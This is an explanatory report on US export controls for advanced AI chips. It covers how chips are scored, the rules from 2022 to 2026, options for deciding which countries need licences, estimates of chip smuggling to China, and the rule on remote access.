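# Extending AI chip export controls beyond China, and the case for controlling advanced GPUs like nuclear materials

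## AI chips, export licences and fissile material: the background

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models. The restrictions began in October 2022 and targeted China. A year later the US government extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries. Officials and outside analysts have since proposed going further, and some of their plans would cover every country outside a group of US allies. Some advocates of tighter control argue that a leading AI model needs advanced chips just as a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so governments should guard and count the chips much as they do nuclear material.

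### AI chips and compute

An AI chip is an advanced GPU (graphics processing unit), a design that grew out of video hardware. It multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running total, performing many thousands of these operations in parallel. Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, which are billions of stored numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Nearly all of that work consists of these multiplications and additions.

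Compute is the amount of calculation that a training run uses or that a stock of chips can deliver. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The H100, a chip released by the US company Nvidia in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so a single H100 would need about 380 years. Ten thousand of them would need two weeks at full speed, and longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Running the finished model also takes many chips. At 16 bits each, 200 billion parameters fill 400 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Nvidia's datasheet. One copy of the model therefore needs at least five chips, and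 a popular service runs many copies.

Nvidia designs the H100, which it says has 80 billion transistors, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. Most of the fast memory beside the processor comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States, which *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists as the main non-Chinese suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

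### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US Commerce Department power over exports of goods with both civil and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. AI chips come under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, so mounting the chips in a server does not avoid the controls. 3A090 covers tensor processing units, neural processors and custom-built chips as well as GPUs, and it applies based on a chip's performance, whatever the maker calls the product.

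A listed item can still be exported, but for certain destinations the exporter must first obtain an export licence, a government permission to ship a given item to a given place, buyer or use. According to CSIS, BIS can also require licences on other grounds. It keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. It can require a licence for a particular end use, such as the production of advanced chips, even when the goods are not on the control list. It can also restrict what American citizens and firms do for a foreign customer, even when no controlled item changes hands.

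How hard a licence is to get depends on the review policy, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces in advance. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good case. Case-by-case review starts from neither presumption. The review policy can matter more than the licence requirement itself. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for buyers in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence, but their chances of getting one improved.

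US law also applies to the goods after they leave the country. If a distributor in Dubai sells a batch of H100s to a customer in a third country, the sale is a re-export, and the distributor may need a US licence even though neither party is American. A sale from one user to another within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer, which can also require a licence under the EAR.

A chip made in a TSMC factory in Taiwan can reach its buyer without entering the United States. BIS controls such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if it was made with equipment that is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American design software and machine tools, so the rule covers practically every leading AI chip, wherever it is made. CSIS found that no US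 ally has a meaningful equivalent. An allied government that wanted to match the American controls could license exports from its own territory but could not control goods abroad as the United States does.

### Scoring a chip: total processing performance

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS gives each a score, its total processing performance (TPP). The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

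TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second already includes the 2, so a reader can just multiply that figure by the bit length. If the chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

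Glenn Lockwood's online hardware notes list the H100 at 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which multiplied by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion, marked with an asterisk as the rate with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. BIS counts performance without sparsity, which is half the datasheet figure and gives the same TPP. The 8-bit rate also gives the same TPP, because the chip does twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long. The H100 would score only about 4,280 with 64-bit numbers, which matter more for scientific simulation than for AI, but BIS uses a chip's highest score.

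The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which the H100 exceeds more than three times over. A second test also covers smaller chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divides a chip's TPP by its area in square millimetres to get its performance density, and a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 still falls in the top category if its density reaches 5.92. Without this test, a manufacturer could split one large design into several small chips, each under the limit, and let the customer wire them together. A lower category covers some weaker data-centre chips, while chips for gaming computers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS kept these thresholds when it reissued the entry in February 2025 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

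Newer rules use the same score for other purposes. Since January 2026, exports to China have had an easier review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H100 is within both limits, with a TPP of 15,830 and a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second. Regulators also add up the scores of many chips into an aggregate TPP. The rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s (12 million divided by 15,830 is 758).

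### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It issued them as an interim final rule, which binds exporters before the agency invites comments. When companies complained about the lack of warning, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile parts. According to CSIS, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly trained a strong May 2024 model on Nvidia A100 chips it had stockpiled before the controls.

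The stated purpose of the controls was to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance. BIS argued that advanced chips, and the AI models that run on them, could help design advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The 2022 chip limits applied to any buyer in China, according to CSIS. The forum primer describes them too narrowly, as limits on sales to companies on the Entity List. The same package restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and required American citizens and firms to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

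Under the 2022 definition, a chip was controlled only if it exceeded both a limit on arithmetic performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was very similar to the H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. BIS concluded that such slightly slower chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it replaced the data-rate test with the TPP and density thresholds, which caught the H800. CSIS reports that DeepSeek used H800s to train its R1 model, whose release in January 2025 caused US stocks to fall.

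The 2023 revision also extended the controls to more countries. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and from 17 November 2023 it required licences for AI chips bound for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Broadly, D:1 holds countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4 holds countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 holds 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS excluded countries, such as Israel, that also appear in groups A:5 or A:6, which consist of closer partners. That left roughly 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to the same countries, so the wider requirement also covered shipments from Taiwan.

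BIS treated most of the newly covered countries much more leniently than China. It adopted a presumption of approval for destinations outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places. A Chinese company therefore could not improve its position by ordering through a subsidiary in the Gulf. For Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, BIS applied a presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some items. China remained the stated reason for the expansion. The summary of the 2023 rule refers to further restricting China's access to critical technologies and contains no separate complaint against the other countries.

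The 2023 rule already required licences for many destinations outside China, so none of the later plans would be the first to take the controls beyond China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the controls in force before November 2026 as generally restricting shipments to China, Macau and companies based there. This is a fair account of where BIS was inclined to refuse licences, but it omits the many other destinations for which exporters still had to apply. Those requirements survived the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide but was never enforced by BIS. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) records that BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that the older requirements still stood. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the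 countries that need licences, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Fissile material, and two separate questions

In arms control, fissile material means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. A sufficient mass of either can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosion, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. The physics of a simple bomb has been public for decades, and the hard part of making one is getting the material. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is little more than one per cent heavier and behaves almost identically in chemical reactions. To separate the two, states run the uranium as a gas through long chains of centrifuges, often thousands of them. Plutonium forms inside nuclear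 reactors, but a state must then extract it from highly radioactive spent fuel. Because a state cannot build a bomb without fissile material, the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrate on keeping track of it.

Supporters of the nuclear analogy think AI chips play a role similar to that of fissile material, because they are a scarce physical input that is very hard to make, in a field where ideas and software spread easily. Their argument is mainly about how strict controls should be. A government could simply license sales, or it could also count every chip and send inspectors to check where each one is. How many countries the controls should cover is a separate question. The October 2022 controls were strict but narrow, targeting China with a presumption that licences would be refused. A year later BIS extended controls to a broad group of other countries, most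 of which faced mild restrictions. In January 2026 the US government relaxed its treatment of China without removing any country from the list. Someone could consistently favour requiring licences worldwide with a presumption of approval, or nuclear-style inspections of chips in only a handful of countries, and a good argument for one would do little to support the other.

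## Which countries would be covered: NATO membership and other ways to draw the line

An exporter has to know before shipping whether a sale needs a licence, so a rule that reaches beyond China must state a test. There are five main candidates. In their pure form they work like this:

- Alliance: the exporter needs a licence for every country outside NATO.
- Trusted list: the exporter needs a licence for every country that the government has not named on a published list.
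- Diversion risk: the exporter needs a licence for countries where the government sees too great a danger of diversion, meaning that a lawfully sold chip ends up with a prohibited buyer.
- Size: the exporter needs a licence once a buyer's purchases pass a set amount of computing power, whatever the country.
- End user: the exporter needs a licence if it knows that a company from a restricted country will use the compute, wherever the chips are.

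The alliance, list and risk tests all sort countries, so each must specify which country counts, which could be where the chips will be located or where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered. US rules use both, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026.

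### A licence requirement is not a ban

A rule that covers more countries can still block fewer chips. Suppose that in a hypothetical year foreign buyers order a million chips, including 100,000 for arms-embargoed countries. Regulators would block 95,000 chips if they refused 95 per cent of the orders for arms-embargoed countries, but only 20,000 if they applied the rule worldwide and refused 2 per cent of all orders.

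BIS has combined the two approaches since 2023, reviewing exports to most of the covered countries leniently and normally refusing those to China. According to A&O Shearman, the November 2026 rule keeps that split and still treats the United Arab Emirates leniently.

Commentators often blur the difference between a ban and a licence requirement. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says the rule prohibited any export of advanced chips to China and Russia. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* more exactly describes a presumption of denial, though it adds that this amounts to an automatic "no". Talk of a ban is more misleading when applied to friendly countries. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, criticises "blanket bans", but under the AI Diffusion Rule a firm in most of the countries concerned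 could have received up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. When the US government drafted a worldwide licence requirement in March 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* (2026) rightly called it "by no means a total export ban".

Even if BIS grants nearly every licence, the exporter must still disclose the buyer and the quantity, BIS can attach conditions, and a later government can start refusing licences without adding any country to the list. Because a data centre takes years to pay for itself, even a mild licence requirement makes American chips a less certain purchase.

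The review policy also affects how much harm a badly drawn line does. Under a presumption of approval, covering a harmless country by mistake causes some paperwork and delay, while exempting a risky one means that BIS never reviews the sale. That favours covering more countries and reviewing applications leniently. The argument is weaker if BIS, which rebuilding.tech describes as "chronically underfunded and understaffed", cannot handle the applications. Approving sales to Switzerland would leave its officials less time to examine suspicious buyers elsewhere.

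### Everyone outside NATO

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal to require licences for all countries outside NATO. In 2025, after the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, Jenner & Block listed four possible replacements, none based on NATO membership: a stricter worldwide regime without tiers, an end to exceptions for small orders, controls aimed at smuggling hotspots such as Southeast Asia, and one-to-one deals with other governments. NATO membership is still a useful test case because it is the simplest way to define "allies" in law. The list of members is public, and officials would not have to judge whether each country belongs on it.

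NATO has 32 members, including the United States. Its founding treaty of 1949 commits them to treat an armed attack on one, in Europe or North America, as an attack on all. The treaty does not require them to control exports of technology. Article 10 allows them to invite only European states to join, so Japan and Australia could not become members. The treaty also has no procedure for expelling a member. Membership is therefore a crude measure of loyalty, because it depends partly on geography and is slow to change when a government's conduct changes.

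The table compares NATO membership with the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, whose members could have bought chips almost freely, and with the country-based licence requirement now in force.

| Country | In NATO? | In the top tier of January 2025? | Licence needed because of the destination since November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Ireland | No | Yes | No |
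| Israel, India, Switzerland | No | No | No |
| Singapore | No | No | Yes, with an exemption for US-owned buyers |
| UAE | No | No | Yes, except for approved entities |
| Poland, Turkey, Hungary | Yes | No | No |

Drawing the line at NATO membership makes the least sense for Taiwan. TSMC makes the leading AI chips there, so exporters would need a licence to send finished chips back to Taiwan. They would also need one for South Korea, which supplies most of the fast memory, and Japan, which makes chipmaking tools and materials. The requirement could limit which chips these countries install in their data centres, but it would do little to keep the technology from them.

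A rule based on NATO membership would control chip exports to Australia, a member of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group, but not to Hungary. Ireland and Switzerland both stay out of military alliances, yet the AI Diffusion Rule put Ireland in the top tier and Switzerland in the second, so neutrality alone cannot have determined their placement. A NATO rule would cover Singapore and the UAE, as BIS's current rule does, but only by coincidence. It would cover Singapore because, like New Zealand, Singapore is outside NATO, regardless of any smuggling there.

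A NATO rule would also exempt some countries that Washington has reason to be wary of. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from its F-35 fighter programme because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles, yet under a pure NATO rule Turkey would have an unconditional right to the chips. Hungary has courted Chinese investment more eagerly than most EU countries. None of this proves that either country would let chips leak to China, and rebuilding.tech lists Turkey among the countries not suspected of widespread diversion. But if the evidence changed, BIS could not respond without rewriting the rule.

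Adding "major non-NATO allies", a status in US law, to the NATO members would bring in Australia, Israel, Japan and South Korea. It would also bring in Thailand, which received the status in 2003, and Brazil, which received it in 2019. BIS put both on its list of countries with a high risk of diversion in November 2026, so a close military relationship evidently does not guarantee that chips will stay where the exporter sent them.

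A check on the parent company would stop a Chinese buyer from getting around the NATO line through a subsidiary in Romania, but a cloud company could still build a data centre inside NATO to serve customers outside it. Hmaidi and Chang give an example in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted Germany but not Austria, so a cloud company with Austrian customers might build in Germany, where it needed no permit. Austria is outside NATO too, so the same could happen under a NATO line, and the Austrian customers would still be able to use the chips remotely. The rule would succeed if its aim is to keep the hardware under an ally's police and customs, but fail if its aim is to limit what non-members can compute.

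### A list of trusted countries

A government can write its own list instead of using NATO membership, as the Biden administration did for the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS names the tier's 18 countries, of which 12 are NATO members: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The other six are Australia, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. CSIS lists Ireland under "Close Western/NATO allies", but Ireland has never joined NATO.

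The rule's top tier included only some US allies. It left out 19 of NATO's 31 members other than the United States, including Greece, Portugal, Poland, the three Baltic states, Turkey and Hungary. Again excluding the United States, 12 countries were in both the top tier and NATO, and 25 were in only one of them.

CSIS suspects that Washington had a second, unofficial criterion, which was whether a country's export controls and enforcement resembled those of the United States. A dependable ally could fall short because it lacked the staff or institutions to stop re-exports, which would explain why Poland was left out despite its firm support for US security policy. But CSIS infers this from which countries were chosen, and enforcement capacity is hard to separate from other reasons for choosing them. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, for example, also have chip industries that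 the United States cannot do without.

A list lets a government weigh loyalty, enforcement and industry together, but an excluded country may not be able to tell what it lacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping country tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better, which shows that people who accept the method can still disagree about where countries belong. Unexplained omissions are also hard to defend. They divided the European Union's single market, with ten members in the top tier and 17 below it, by Hmaidi and Chang's count.

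Lists can also sort the same country differently for different purposes. The November 2026 rule does not require a licence to ship AI chips to Israel merely because the destination is Israel, but it makes it harder for some Israeli companies to have chips made. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a chip designer can qualify as "authorized" only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 or A:5, which cover closer partners. Israel is in neither group. Designers without that status face extra licensing when a factory ships their advanced chips, unless BIS has approved them individually.

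The UAE shows that one label per country can be too coarse. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) describes the UAE's old classification as a mixed signal because it treated a close security partner, on paper, as a serious diversion risk. In July 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), BIS gave the UAE a better status for general trade by moving it into group A:5, but created a separate system for AI chips, under which it approves particular entities rather than the whole country.

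### Countries with a high risk of diversion

A test based on diversion addresses the concern behind the controls more directly than one based on whether a country is friendly, but diversion is hard to measure. The country groups that BIS used in 2023, which covered 43 countries according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), were drawn up years before H100 smuggling began and did not include Malaysia or Singapore.

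The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added those two and three others in November 2026 because of diversion. The summary of its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to a "higher-than-normal risk", while the background section calls the risk "unacceptable". These standards differ because some countries will always be riskier than normal, even if smuggling almost disappears, whereas an unacceptable risk implies a level below which a country could come off the list.

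Independent analysts and BIS have chosen slightly different countries. rebuilding.tech proposed stricter limits for groups D:1 and D:4 and six other countries, citing modelling of where diversion might be happening. BIS later chose four of those six, leaving out India and the Philippines, and added Brazil. The two lists overlap fairly well in Southeast Asia but not much elsewhere. rebuilding.tech recommends revising its list once chips can report their location, because that would show where they go.

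A country's own enforcement may not keep it off the list. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reports that in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for US AI chips leaving or passing through the country. BIS still listed Malaysia sixteen months later. It may have found the permits ineffective, or it may have given more weight to Malaysia's very large data-centre industry, which has more chips that could be diverted.

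Drawing the line by diversion risk burdens honest buyers in listed countries and relies on BIS knowing enough about unlisted ones. Smugglers can also adapt. Once exports to Malaysia need a licence, a middleman can register a company in a country where they don't, and the official figures on diversion will lag behind the move. BIS has tried to allow for this in its rule, under which the Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. The rule also exempts buyers in the five listed countries if they or their ultimate parents have headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. In effect, BIS is relying on American owners to safeguard their chips even in risky countries.

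### Large purchases

Under a size test, controls depend on what a buyer could do with the hardware rather than on whether the buyer is trusted. At full speed, 1,700 H100s would train the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about 82 days, while 200 would take nearly two years. A threshold can therefore exempt universities and small firms while covering anyone who could train a large model quickly.

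Harmless projects can be large, however, and a weather service might order as many chips as a weapons laboratory. Small orders can also pose a risk, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Any fixed limit would also become looser or stricter in effect as chips and training methods improve.

The larger weakness is that buyers can split their orders. rebuilding.tech notes that a smuggler can register a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars. It proposed cutting the licence-free allowance in riskier countries from 1,700 to 200 H100s per firm a year, unless the chips had approved security features. A smuggler would then need 85 shell companies instead of ten to collect 17,000 chips in a year. Registering them would still add little to the smuggler's costs, because the 200 H100s each company could buy cost about $5 million at the proposal's prices.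 The lower limit would help mainly by forcing the smuggler to make more purchases, each of which might make a seller suspicious.

A government can instead combine order-size thresholds with diplomacy. The March 2026 draft would have required an agreement between governments for the largest orders, with security assurances and commitments to invest in American AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware. Buyers would find it harder to stay below a threshold by splitting an order if they were buying a whole data centre.

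### Whoever finally uses the compute

All the tests described so far can miss a Chinese company that rents chips abroad without owning any. US policy deliberately left this possibility open for years. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was outside its export rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

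The November 2026 rule adds an end-user test. An exporter needs a licence for any country, including NATO members, if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP (about 758 H100s) to or for companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. BIS decides these applications case by case.

This line still depends on nationality, so it covers a Chinese company designing medicines but not a dangerous user from a country that is not under embargo. Use matters only for one exemption, which covers commercial recommender systems that rank products or posts for a shop or a social network. A&O Shearman notes that a system generating text, images or software does not qualify.

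Incorporating elsewhere should not help a restricted company in principle, because the test follows the ultimate parent and even covers an independent customer that trains models on the company's behalf. But unlike a country's NATO membership, the identity of a cloud customer's own customers is usually private, so in practice the test depends on what the exporter can find out. BIS puts the burden of finding out on the exporter. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), if a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping, or BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

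Data centre operators must keep monitoring their customers, since a lawful installation can come to need a licence when its customers change. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing they sell to restricted companies from the rest. Even then, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether an operator must add together the chips used by unrelated customers. Twenty unrelated Chinese customers renting 700 H100s each, for example, would use 14,000 chips between them, though none would exceed the threshold alone.

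## Reasons given for covering more countries: diversion, offshore data centres and bargaining power

Supporters of wider controls give three reasons for licensing chip sales to countries that pose no threat themselves. Some buyers there pass chips on to China. Companies may build the largest AI data centres abroad, where the US government has less power over them. And a government whose companies need licences has a reason to offer Washington something in return. Each reason has to be judged separately, since someone who thinks smuggling is negligible could still worry about a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. Each would also lead to different rules. Rules to stop smuggling would focus on the countries that smugglers use, rules for offshore data centres on very large orders, and rules meant to gain bargaining power on the governments with most to offer.

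### How many smuggled chips reach China

The argument from diversion depends on how many chips are smuggled. If smugglers moved a few thousand a year, licensing every sale to Malaysia would be a heavy response. Analysts once thought the trade was about that size. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2023) guessed that hundreds, or plausibly low thousands, of controlled chips would enter China in 2023.

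In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) give a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, meaning they thought the true number was equally likely to be higher or lower. They had no count to work from, so they ran a simulation that picked a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times to see how much the results varied.

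Grunewald and Fist's main model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. They assumed 38 to 150 vendors, because the Wall Street Journal had reported about 70. They assumed each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of these ranges, about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month each, give 117,000 chips a year. A second model covers cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia that buy chips openly and pass some on. It assumes one to ten companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 per cent chance that only the vendors mattered in 2024, 20 per cent that both routes did, and 5 per cent that the whole framework was wrong.

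The estimate depends heavily on how many chips each vendor is assumed to sell. The press reports Grunewald and Fist collected average about 200 chips per vendor a year, and at that rate 75 vendors would have sold only 15,000. They allowed for much higher sales because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because larger operations may have escaped notice. That is reasonable, but it accounts for most of the difference between 15,000 and their estimate of 140,000. Their range is 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

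A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is higher, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of compute, so one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as more than two. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated smuggling in two ways and combined the results. It first added up publicly alleged cases, which came to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total because some allegations may be false, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method modelled vendors in China much as Grunewald and Fist had, and gave 700,000. The detection rate is the weak point, because Epoch AI based it partly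 on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud and allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, extended the 2024 estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compared the three:

| Estimate | Year | Chips: median (90% range) | H100-equivalents: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
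| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The similar results are weaker confirmation than they seem, because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's estimate and Epoch AI's vendor model uses many of their ranges. Epoch AI's list of cases is new evidence, but two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the compute listed, and both were still allegations when the list was published.

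### What officials have alleged

The larger of those cases concerns Super Micro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers assembled in the United States to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One of them, a Super Micro co-founder, pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Epoch AI notes that the indictment traces $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary company but explicitly places only $510 million of them in China, although prosecutors allege that most of the intermediary's orders went there.

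The other large entry is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected it with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but it announced no charges in the statement. The following week the US government put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

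Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 chips for Megaspeed is the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs that the company had imported, according to press reports, and the equivalent of about 86,000 that Nvidia found when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Malaysia's trade ministry says it never gave Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary a permit to re-export chips, and it is checking with customs whether any left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

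A smaller case fits the diversion argument better. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company, over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he claimed to be selling to customers in Malaysia and Singapore while the servers went on to China. At the time, exporters needed no licence to ship to either country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The Department of Justice says prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

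### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips through remote access, which BIS long treated as outside its export rules. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy H100s, but a Malaysian company could buy them without one and rent them to Chinese customers. Until November 2026, such rentals were generally lawful, as Epoch AI explains, if the customer was not under sanctions and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose. A&O Shearman confirms that Chinese companies rented capacity in Southeast Asia this way.

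Nobody seems to have published a total for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Rentals leave no customs record, and the smuggling estimates exclude them. But single projects can be large. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, citing the New York Times, describes a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers. Its computing power is expected to go to a large Chinese technology company. The Earthmade indictment mentions 27 H100 servers bought for $7.6 million. At that price, with the usual eight chips per server, $200 million would buy about 5,700 H100s, more than seven times the number at which BIS now requires a licence for such a project. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens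 AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance*, but those data centres serve customers of many nationalities.

Chinese companies can train commercial models as well on rented chips as on smuggled ones. Rented chips are probably less useful to the Chinese army, which would have to run secret work in a foreign data centre whose operator could cut off its access. Remote access therefore matters most to people who want to slow Chinese AI in general, and an end-user test serves them better than extending export controls to more countries.

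### From smuggling to wider licensing

Even if the estimates are about right, they are not enough to show that BIS should require licences for sales to more countries. It must also be true that chips are being diverted through places where sellers need no licence, that requiring one would stop a good share of them, and that smugglers could not easily move elsewhere.

The allegations about Earthmade and Megaspeed fit the claim that chips leave through licence-free countries. Sales statistics are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because a billing address does not show where chips end up. Grunewald and Fist thought it suspicious that Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Singapore's prime minister has since explained that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. According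 to Head Topics, Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue was 22 per cent in 2025 figures, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there.

A licence requirement would make diversion easier to prosecute. Without one, prosecutors have to show that a seller knew a shipment to Malaysia would continue to China. If Malaysia were covered, shipping there without a licence would itself be a violation, and an exporter who applied for one would have to give BIS the buyer's name before the chips left. The requirement would not stop every scheme, because an exporter who would lie to a manufacturer about his customer might also lie to BIS.

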